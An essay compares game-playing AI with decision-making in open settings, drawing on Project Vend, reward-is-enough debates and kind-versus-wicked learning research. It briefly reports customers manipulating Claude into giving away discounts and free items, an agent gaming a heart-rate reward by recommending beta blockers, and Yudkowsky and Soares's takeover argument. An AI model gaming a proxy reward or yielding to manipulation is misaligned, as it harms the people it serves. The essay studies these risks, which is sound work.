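# Does Superhuman Play in Closed Games Predict Superhuman Decisions in Open Worlds?

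## What the question asks

A chess player choosing a move and a shopkeeper choosing what to stock both have to commit before they know how good the choice is. Computer programs now do both jobs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Experts had expected that level of play to be at least ten years away, according to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and machine learning (Plaat, 2026). In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and concluded in *Project Vend* that it would not hire the model for the job. People often take a program's success at games as a sign that it will also do well at work like running a shop.

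The two decisions differ first in their options. A typical chess position offers around 35 legal moves, and a program can list them all. The model running the office shop had no complete list of the products it could sell. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other staff wanted one too, and the shop was soon taking orders for metal novelties. Someone else offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and the model only promised to keep the request in mind.

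### Closed games and open worlds

Chess and Go are closed games, which have fixed, known rules, a limited set of legal moves and an exact result. Running a shop takes place in an open world, where nobody has fully specified the rules, options and goals, and other people and events can change them.

| What a closed game has | What the shop has instead |
|---|---|
| Known rules | Some laws and contracts, plus tastes and supplier prices that shift without notice |
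| A listed set of moves | Any product at any price, provided the shopkeeper thinks of it |
| An exact result | Profit to date, which depends on when the owner closes the books and leaves out goodwill |
| A perfect simulator | A rough guess at demand, or a trial on real customers |
| Unlimited free retries | Trials that cost money and time, and that customers remember |
| Opponents who must obey the same rules | Customers, rivals and suppliers who can do things the shopkeeper never allowed for |

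Anthropic's model had a lot of trouble with the last row. Chess players can't ask their opponents for free pieces, but customers persuaded the model over the office chat to give them discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube.

A closed game can still have an enormous number of positions and hide information from its players. Plaat puts the number of possible Go positions at about 10^170. Poker players cannot see one another's cards, and players of StarCraft, a war game in which everyone moves at once, see only part of the map. Plaat considers both games closer to real decisions than chess is. They are still closed, because a rulebook or software determines what players may do and who has won.

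### How the programs learn

The simulator and the ability to retry freely matter so much because game programs learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a program for actions that lead to better results, without giving it a set of correct answers. After each action, the program receives a new situation and a positive or negative reward, and over many trials it learns which actions work best. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy of the program, so an extra game requires only computing time.

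DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in this way, without studying human games. But it had the large advantage of knowing the rules perfectly, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains. It used the rules to work out the position that would follow any sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it.

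To train a shopkeeper the same way, developers would need software that could compute how customers will respond to a 10% price rise. Few fields have software that exact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists healthcare, robotics and self-driving cars as areas where large amounts of data are hard to collect and a close enough model is hard or impossible to build. Self-play is also limited to certain problems. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), it suits those where competition between two players generates the data the system needs. Two copies of a shopkeeping program could compete on price, but this would not generate data about real customers.

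Anthropic's shopkeeper was developed differently. It ran on Claude, a language model, which is an AI system that developers first train to predict text and then train further, partly by reinforcement learning, to answer questions and to act. Claude starts with what people have written about shops and needs no simulator of this particular one. Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting it take many actions in a row with tools. The shop agent could search the web, email the people who restocked the fridge, chat with customers and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes on balances and projected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not have fitted into the amount of text that the model can process at once.

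### Late, noisy and misleading results

Any person or program that learns from results depends on the quality of those results, which can be poor in three separate ways.

Feedback is delayed when the result arrives long after the decision. A student who stays in school to get a better job finds out years later whether it worked. In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman built a mathematical model of a plant manager who divides workers' time between production, which brings results at once, maintenance, which takes longer, and process improvement, which takes longest. They deliberately made the task easy, with a single best division of time that never changes. They then tried four ways of learning, from repeating what had worked before to running regressions with the correct equation. All four found the best division when results were immediate.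 With delays, performance could stay well below the best, and the simulated manager could come to treat the poor result as the best available. Since this problem did not depend on the learning method, a better learner may not avoid it. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* found a similar weakness in people who ran a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both experienced managers and ordinary participants towards strategies with quick returns.

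Chess and Go have delays too. The result comes only at the end, and the effects of a stone in Go usually come later than a program can look ahead. But a program can return to the same position and play on from it thousands of times, which the student cannot do with a school career.

Feedback is noisy when the result depends partly on chance. A shop that orders far too much ice cream will still sell all of it if the weekend turns hot, and the owner may conclude that the order was good. Seeing the results of many weekends usually corrects this kind of mistake, as long as conditions stay the same over that time.

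Feedback misleads when it rewards the wrong action. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service and they tip more, so his belief looks correct whether or not he can tell. Repeating this routine would only make him more confident. To test his belief, he would have to give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he doesn't, and risk losing income.

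For this reason Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish noise from systematic error. They call a setting "kind" if experience there matches the situations in which people will use it, even if the setting is noisy. The waiter's setting is "wicked". They add that predictions can be harder to make in a very noisy kind setting than in some wicked ones, so the labels do not rank settings by difficulty.

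Sales records can mislead shops. When a product sells out, the till stops recording demand, so the day's low sales can look like low interest. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers perishable goods at an upmarket European chain, where software proposed each order and staff could change it. Staff cut the proposed order about 15% of the time when there had been no recent stockout, and about 21% of the time after one. Those cuts made another stockout more likely. The data don't show why staff made the cuts, and another habit, keeping orders close to the size of past ones, predicted cuts more strongly. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from people who mistake recorded sales for demand.

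The three defects can occur separately. A poker hand ends within minutes and the chips won or lost measure the result exactly, but a player who bet correctly may lose to a lucky card, so the feedback is prompt and exact but noisy. The waiter's tip is also prompt, but it is misleading. In practice the defects often occur together. When managers press workers to produce more, output rises at once, but the harm from skipped maintenance appears months later. Rahmandad and colleagues describe how such managers come to believe firmly in a harmful policy.

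### What "superhuman" means

A program is superhuman at a task when it is reliably better than the best human at that task. Games make this easy to establish, because two players can meet as often as anyone likes and the rules decide who won. Chess organisers turn the results into numbers with the Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. In the form that Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, sets out, a player's expected score is

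expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, D is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. If D is 400, then 10^(−1) is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The stronger player should collect about 91 points from 100 games, some of them through draws.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls its scale "an arbitrary one" in its regulations, and its official table, which rounds a little differently, gives 0.92 for a gap of 400. Ratings also compare players only within the pool where they were earned, as the chess site Lichess warns its users. Magnus Carlsen, the top human, is rated 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics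 (5th September 2026)*, gives the chess program Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, each for a different variant of the game. The formula would give Carlsen about one point in 370 games against the first rating and about one in 1,670 against the second. Neither estimate deserves much trust, since he has played in neither pool. Stockfish is certainly far stronger than Carlsen, but the size of the gap is a guess.

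Even in chess, the rating scale has needed correction. Milvang found in 2015 that results between rated players did not match the official probabilities, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed its ratings to make results match the probabilities again. A high rating also does not mean perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs like AlphaZero can become champions without becoming true experts, especially in games where the best move depends on a hidden overall structure that self-play rarely reveals.

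Open worlds seldom have anything like Elo ratings, which need many contests under the same conditions with results that everyone accepts. Two shopkeepers cannot run the same shop in the same month. If they take turns, the season and the customers will have changed, and one month's profit is a noisy measure. The owners may also disagree on the score, since one wants cash this year and another wants loyal customers. Researchers can get around these problems by simulating the business. In *AutoVend* (2026), language-model agents manage a network of vending machines in which every restock requires a paid visit, and four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based inventory method. The comparison is clean because the simulation restores fixed rules and a common score, but it doesn't show whether the five agents would finish in the same order with real machines and real customers.

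### Three meanings of "predict"

People who ask whether mastery of games predicts good decisions elsewhere may have any of three things in mind, and the answers can differ.

The question could be asking whether the same program will do well elsewhere. We naturally expect this of people who excel at something, and Plaat suggests that we carry the habit over to machines: when a device does something that would take a very clever person, we assume that the device is clever in general. That expectation can be badly wrong. DeepMind trained AlphaZero from scratch for each game, so the version that had mastered chess could not play Go. It could output only chess moves, so it had no way to express a decision in another setting, such as an order for more soft drinks.

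Another question is whether the same method will do well elsewhere. AlphaZero's record looks much better here, because one method produced superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. So the method transfers, at least among board games whose rules the program knows perfectly, even though the program itself does not. Whether the method would also work in a shop depends on what can replace the simulator.

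The last is whether the models that rank highest at games also rank highest at other work. AlphaZero only plays games, so it can't help answer this, but language models can attempt both. Suppose a firm tested ten language models at chess and then at running a shop, and the two rankings matched. The chess scores would then help the firm choose a model to run a shop, even if playing chess had taught the models nothing about shops, since larger models with longer training might be better at both. To learn whether chess itself had helped, developers would have to train two models the same way, except for extra chess in one, and compare how much money they made running a shop.

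## The case that mastering games forecasts mastery elsewhere

Most people who treat game results as a forecast argue that the methods that learned to win at Go can learn to succeed at almost anything, and that games came first because they were the easiest place to start. Few of them think that a chess program itself could run a shop. Others use chess to show what it is like to face someone who chooses better than you do. Still others point out that in under six years, programs came to cope with hidden cards, real-time play and negotiation.

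### Learning by trial against a reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the general argument in *Reward is enough*, where they proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and his co-author Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent's goal is to maximise the total, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T over T steps. The environment is everything outside the part that makes decisions, even a robot's own arm, and it may be simulated or real, certain or uncertain, so playing Go and working in a kitchen can both be described as the same kind of problem.

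The argument runs as follows:

1. People can express a wide variety of goals as rewards.
2. In a complex environment, an agent needs many different abilities to collect a lot of reward.
3. An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward will acquire the abilities that its environment repeatedly demands.
4. Programs have already learned in this way in games, so the same kind of learning should produce broader abilities in richer environments.

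"Reward Is Enough", by Silver and colleagues, argues that pursuing a single goal can require many abilities. A squirrel trying to stay fed, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who are watching. In Go, researchers used to treat openings, shapes, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own technique, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together as parts of one way of playing, from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues think the choice of goal matters surprisingly little. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and found a company.

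Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its proponents repeat it without offering specific evidence. That is a little harsh, since Go, chess, Atari video games and robotic gripping are specific enough. But Silver and colleagues concede that all of these are far narrower than the world an animal faces. The third premise is also nearly true by definition, since an agent that can keep improving its total reward in the human world must have the abilities this takes. Whether any agent can do so from a feasible amount of experience remains open. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee, but they conjecture that powerful agents will manage it in practice. They also accept that learning over a very long stretch of experience is impossible without some feedback along the way. For example,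 a shopkeeper who judged a strategy only by annual profit would get perhaps 30 results in a career.

The first premise has critics too. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number cannot capture everything an intelligent agent has to balance. Silver and colleagues had already noted that one number can combine several objectives, each with a weight. A shop owner would then have to decide how many dollars of this month's profit a loyal customer is worth. Many owners would not know, and the agent would act on whatever figure they guessed.

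By 2025, Silver and Sutton were more open about the limits of what games had achieved. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to reality, because games are closed problems with one exact reward, while real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that seem ill-defined. Language models handled a wider range of problems by learning from human writing. But in Silver and Sutton's view, developers gained that breadth by giving up an agent's ability to discover things for itself, which had let AlphaZero find new strategies in chess and Go. They want to recover this ability by letting agents learn from the results of their own actions in the world.

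This requires a source of rewards. Developers commonly train language models on ratings from people who read the answers. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" because nobody has yet tried the advice, and they argue that an agent trained this way cannot find strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals from the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, a rater can approve a cake recipe after reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake can say whether it was good.

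They say many such signals exist, including profit, exam results, error rates and energy consumption. To turn these into a reward for a particular user, they suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The agent then learns to raise that number. The user's occasional reports of satisfaction adjust how the network combines the signals, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of independent learning.

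For goals that take months, they want agents that retain what they learn from day to day and build a world model, which predicts how each action will affect the environment and the reward. The agent could test plans in the model and correct it as real results come in. The model would replace the rules AlphaZero was given, but the agent would have to learn it, and it could be wrong.

Grounded signals can still mislead. Beta blockers, a class of heart drug, lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, so an agent rewarded for a low heart rate would have reason to recommend them. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct such rewards gradually, as managers change a target when they see staff gaming it, but they admit that this isn't guaranteed to work. Somebody also has to notice the problem, and a user who likes the falling numbers may report satisfaction for months. Silver and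 Sutton also accept that drug trials can't be rushed, and that this may slow the progress of AI itself.

Proponents' best example beyond board games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more using a system that checks each step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics is far richer than Go, so the example extends the method's reach, but AlphaProof still relied on a checker as exact as the rules of chess.

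Silver has since built a company on the idea. His London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training on human data. That goes further than AlphaProof, which began with human proofs, and it gives up the pre-training that let Anthropic's model deal with suppliers and customers on its first day in the shop.

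Sutton has co-founded a different company, Oak Lab, and holds what he and his co-founder call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises it as the view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. If Sutton is right, no simulator will be rich enough to train an agent fully, and agents will have to do much of their learning in the real world, where trials are slow and cost money.

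### Being outmatched at chess

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Unlike Silver, they use chess to show what a person can and cannot know about a stronger opponent. They do not suggest that playing chess makes a program good at anything else.

*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that a person playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 could not predict its moves, because anybody who could would play at least as well as Stockfish. Yet the person could easily predict who would win, even though the moves decide the result. The supplement's explanation is that the rules settle what follows from every position, but no person can work all of it out. If a beginner gives up a queen for nothing, a spectator sees a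 blunder, but if Stockfish does it, the spectator should conclude that the sacrifice probably works, and so learns something about chess from the move.

Elo ratings show how confidently we can predict who will win at chess. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates his own rating at about 1100 and that of Stockfish 14, an older version of the chess engine, at 3549. At those ratings, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games.

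Yudkowsky and Soares extend the chess example to AI systems that act in the world. They argue that as such systems get smarter, their actions become harder to foresee, but it becomes easier to foresee that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". For this to hold outside chess, a system's advantage in choosing actions must be big enough to settle the outcome there too. The argument also assumes that skill at choosing actions is one general thing, which a machine could have more of than any person. This assumption is easy to miss in the chess example because in chess there is only one thing to be good at.

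*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* argues that humans inherited a broad ability to learn. Our distant ancestors rarely built anything more complicated than a spear, so evolution cannot have given us a specific talent for building moon rockets. The paper also argues that this ability comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas a variant of the method behind AlphaGo did well at chess and Atari games too. To illustrate the difference, the paper describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can get anywhere and could even help plan the streets of another town. The paper concludes that generality should be judged by how much a system can learn, not by how much it knows.

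A critic can answer that high skill often comes without such breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar better than people and calculators are better at arithmetic. Chess programs are a similar case. Stockfish's skill may be uneven even within chess. According to *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, it misjudges some fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, that strong human players understand. It still wins, so a dominant record need not reflect a better general grasp of the game.

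Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They say that neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo's successors could have driven to the store for milk. They also admit that nobody has a mature theory of generality and that they cannot quantify it. Their defence makes it plausible that a broadly capable machine could exist, since people are already broadly capable, but it gives no way to infer a program's breadth from its chess rating. By their own test, one would have to see how quickly the program learned something new.

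The other claim, that a large advantage settles the outcome, is weakened by the fact that chess players start with equal pieces. titotal started with extra pieces against Stockfish to find out how much material would make up for the difference in skill. With a queen and two rooks against a bare king, anyone who knows the basic checkmates will win, however skilled the opponent. Some games also have a low skill ceiling, which is the best result any decision-maker could reach with the information available. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player can only draw with a careful child. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes the same point using chess programs, arguing that even though AlphaZero would easily beat every grandmaster, superintelligence is not omnipotence.

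Yudkowsky and Soares answer the handicap objection by comparing people with animals. A falcon dives through the air at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface, yet people, whose bodies are much worse at both, have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they built. In chess, a player who is far enough behind has to lose because nobody can invent a new piece. An open world allows inventions, so being the better chooser may help more there than in chess. This is a good reply, but people built many submarines that failed before they had one that worked. Reasoning alone was not enough, and a machine that had to learn from its own failures would face the same wait.

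### Barriers that fell in turn

Within a few years of mastering Go, programs had also learned to handle games with hidden facts, little time to think and other people. A sceptic could have cited each of these as a way that real decisions differ from Go.

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so the right bet depends on what the others hold and what they will infer from the bet. A good player must therefore bluff, but not too often. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Libratus learned by playing against itself, working out how much more each alternative action would have won, and choosing the better actions more often. In two-player games where one player's loss is the other's gain, this process approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat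 on average. That guarantee does not hold with more than two players, but Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map they can only partly see, and everyone acts at once instead of taking turns. In April 2019, OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil. It made around 20,000 decisions in a game and had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Because a win comes so late, its developers also rewarded it along the way for things like gold and kills. They restricted the matches to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

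DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II later that year. Its published result was Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players, which is not superhuman and falls short of Kahn's claim that it could beat the world's best players. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2019 that the program first learned to imitate people from 971,000 of their games.

Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe, also involves negotiation in ordinary language. Seven players make and break alliances in private messages, then reveal their orders simultaneously. Self-play is a poor way to train for it, because copies of one program can settle on conventions that no human player shares. Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, therefore combined planning with a language model trained on human players' messages. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players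 who had played more than one game.

People who argue from this record see a trend in which each feature that supposedly protected human judgement stopped doing so once somebody worked on it seriously. They note that experts had expected Go to take about a decade longer than it did. Silver and Sutton add the examples of Stratego, car racing in Gran Turismo, a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube, and the cooling of data centres, which is not a game.

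But the results became weaker as the games became more open. Libratus beat top professionals, OpenAI Five beat the champions in a reduced version of the game, AlphaStar fell short of the best players, and Cicero was a very good amateur. This may reflect how long each team kept going as much as the difficulty of the games, since Meta never spent years trying to make Cicero a champion. The growing need for human data is harder to explain by effort. Libratus used none, AlphaStar needed nearly a million human games to get started, and Cicero could not have negotiated without human messages.

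The more direct objection is that the developers relaxed one or two properties at a time and kept the others. *Status quo engines AI essay* points out that in games generally, a developer can tell an algorithm exactly what winning means and let it play millions of games under uniform conditions. This was true of poker and Dota 2 as well as Go. No simulator could reproduce Cicero's human opponents, but the rules of Diplomacy still defined every legal order, and players could count territories to see who was ahead.

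Silver and Sutton do not dispute this, since they wrote that game-trained agents failed to carry their abilities into the real world. They argue that agents should overcome the remaining barriers too, once they have the broad knowledge of a language model and can act on the world through computers. The record gives some support for the role of language knowledge, because Cicero learned language from people and then planned with it. It gives almost no support for learning without an exact score, since every game on the list had one.

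## The case that games are a special kind of problem

An exact score lets developers train a program, and it also makes a human player's experience trustworthy. A chess player who loses finds out at once, and nobody can dispute the result. Psychologists have long asked when experience improves people's judgment and when it only makes them more confident. They conclude that this depends more on the type of work than on the person doing it, and that chess is one of the most favourable cases. Those who think games are a special kind of problem rely mainly on this research and extend it from people to machines.

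### Kind and wicked environments

In the early 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital was famous for spotting typhoid fever very early. He believed the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers before announcing who would fall ill. He was always right, because he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid, so he got plenty of feedback that supported a false belief. Robin Hogarth took the story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas and used it in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, as Hogarth and colleagues recount. Feedback in such an environment is poor, misleading or missing, while in a kind environment it is accurate and plentiful, and links each result to the right action.

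*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of research on experts, describes video games as a good example of the kindest possible environment. The cues are easy to see, and the same action keeps having the same effect. A player who misjudges a jump can try again seconds later and soon has hundreds of attempts to learn from. In everyday life, people often get only one attempt at a big decision. Even small habits can go untested, as when a commuter always drives the usual way home and never learns how long the other routes take.

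Hogarth and colleagues later made the distinction more precise by separating the learning setting, where people gather experience, from the target setting, where they use it. An environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from chance differences, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their main example is a personnel manager who has seen how past recruits with different test scores performed and now uses the test to choose among new applicants.

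| How the two settings compare | The personnel manager's case | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They match | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from chance | Scores predict performance, but only roughly | Kind |
| Experience leaves out part of the target | The firm never hired low scorers, so the manager can't know how they would have done | Wicked |
| Experience includes cases that no longer occur | The local university has lowered its standards, so the best candidates no longer apply, and the manager hasn't noticed | Wicked |
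| The settings overlap only partly, for a systematic reason | Recruits get excellent mentors, so the test looks better than it is | Wicked |
| The settings have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which has no bearing on the job | Wicked |

The physician's case resembles that of the mentored recruits, since his own actions helped produce the results he had predicted. In other cases, experience is missing. Sales records stop when a product sells out, and failed firms disappear from view, so the survivors make success look common to someone planning a new business. Managers can also create the gap themselves if they abandon a new process after a bad first week and never find out whether it would have worked.

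More experience corrects for chance, but it may not help when the mismatch has a systematic cause. A personnel manager who hires another thousand high scorers still knows nothing about low scorers. Hogarth and colleagues think people usually assume that the two settings match because that is simplest. Even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no good way to correct for them. Change alone does not make a setting wicked if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with winters.

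Chess fits the top row of the table almost exactly, because practice games and tournament games have the same rules. Diplomacy is also a closed game but fits less well. A program that trains only against copies of itself faces the same rules when it plays people, but the other players behave differently.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein for studying experts whose intuition works. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed about most things.

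Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews. He and his colleagues expected a commander under pressure to compare two possible plans, but most came up with only one. The commander imagined how the plan would go, adjusted it if something looked wrong, and turned to another only if the problem was hard to fix. This worked because more than ten years of real and imagined fires had taught these commanders to recognise situations. Kahneman's formative experience was interviewing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

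Confidence is therefore a poor guide, and Kahneman and Klein suggest checking two other things:

- **A regular environment.** The situation must contain cues that are reliably tied to what happens next, or to the results of possible actions. They call this validity.
- **A chance to learn the cues.** The person needs long practice, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

A burning building probably gives some early sign that it is about to collapse. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. When researchers asked about particular incidents, the nurses identified a range of signs, a few of them the opposite of those in adults. In the stock market, by contrast, any public information that reliably predicted a share's future price would already have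 changed today's price. Kahneman and Klein would trust the experienced nurse's intuition over the experienced trader's, however good the trader's past results looked.

Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples of environments that are regular but still uncertain. In both, the best moves reliably improve the odds, although any one of them may fail. Poker is a closed game, but war is one of the most open human activities. If Kahneman and Klein are right about war, the lack of a rulebook does not by itself prevent people from becoming skilled.

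Professionals can also be expert in some of their tasks and not in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the normal case. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

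Larrick and Feiler attribute the analyst's case to competition. Many experts are good at valuing companies, so share prices already reflect their skill, and the remaining differences in their results are mostly chance. They find the same pattern in American football, where every professional team evaluates college players well and none is reliably better at it than the others. Research on chess players outside chess raises the separate question of whether skill carries over to a different field at all.

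Psychologists had disagreed about experts for years, and Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that they had been studying different professions. Researchers on decision making had looked mainly at experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers on thinking and memory had looked mainly at fields whose subject matter does not change, such as physics. Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experts performed.

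| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, test pilots, chess masters | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

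Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, when the same kind of problem came up repeatedly and when feedback was available. They also did better with things than with people. Chess masters are the only game players listed among the experts who did well, and the same group includes people who grade grain and inspect cattle. So the research sets chess apart from stockbroking, but it does not show that games are the only area where people can become reliably skilled.

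### What Tetlock found about political experts

The best-known evidence of experts forecasting badly comes from Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock scored the forecasts in two ways. Calibration measures whether events that an expert rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the expert gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who always spreads the points almost evenly can score well on calibration and badly on discrimination.

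A review in the Iowa City Public Library's catalogue entry for *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, reports that he analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they called sure things did not. Collins adds that the experts, who typically had a doctorate and 12 years in their field, barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. They did beat Berkeley undergraduates.

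Style of thinking made more difference than years of experience or working within one's own specialism, neither of which mattered much. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who combined many smaller ideas and distrusted big ones "foxes". Foxes did better on both measures. When events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

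Kahneman and Klein attributed the forecasting failures in Tetlock's work to the environment, and called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". They argued that the 20th century would have been very different, in ways nobody could have predicted, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

That goes further than the evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find silly, so the study tested experts only on questions where they were unsure or disagreed. The economist Robin Hanson replied beneath the post that this was a fine hypothesis that somebody ought to test.

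Tetlock has also objected to how people use his results. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) wrote that his earlier study did not show that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. It also did not show that forecasts beyond five years are futile, since it had no data on them. They then scored some leftover forecasts from 1988 and 1997, the last of which reached their 25-year deadline in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

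The evidence is thin, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Still, the evidence suggests that in politics, as in auditing, experts have skill on some questions but not on others.

### Open does not mean wicked

Firefighting shows that the difference between closed and open settings is not the same as the difference between kind and wicked ones. It is an open world, because nobody has listed the moves available to a fire commander or the things a building may contain, and the people inside may do anything. It is also fairly kind, because flames spread in regular ways and a commander sees within minutes whether the water is working. Kahneman and Klein rate the environment as fairly high in validity, but they note that commanders had no opportunity to learn how a skyscraper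 behaves when the heat shielding around its structural supports is damaged.

The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose a chess player practises only against a beginner who falls for the same trap every time. Chess is still a closed game with an exact result, but the player will learn that the trap wins and then lose to anyone who knows how to avoid it.

Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an article for people in business, argues that Hogarth used "wicked" mainly to describe the conditions in which people learn, rather than a fixed property of a field. In emergency medicine, for example, symptoms give doctors real cues about disease, but the doctors rarely learn how their patients fared after leaving. If a hospital sent them the outcomes, their learning would improve although the medicine would be the same. Investors do something similar when they write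 down their reasons for a decision to compare with the result years later.

If the wickedness of a learning environment depends partly on how people arrange their learning, people may eventually become skilled in open settings. Record keeping will not help everywhere, because some settings have no cues to learn from.

### The extra premise about machines

These researchers all wrote about people. Their findings are evidence about AI only if a machine's skill depends on the quality of its experience in the same way a person's does, which is only partly safe to assume.

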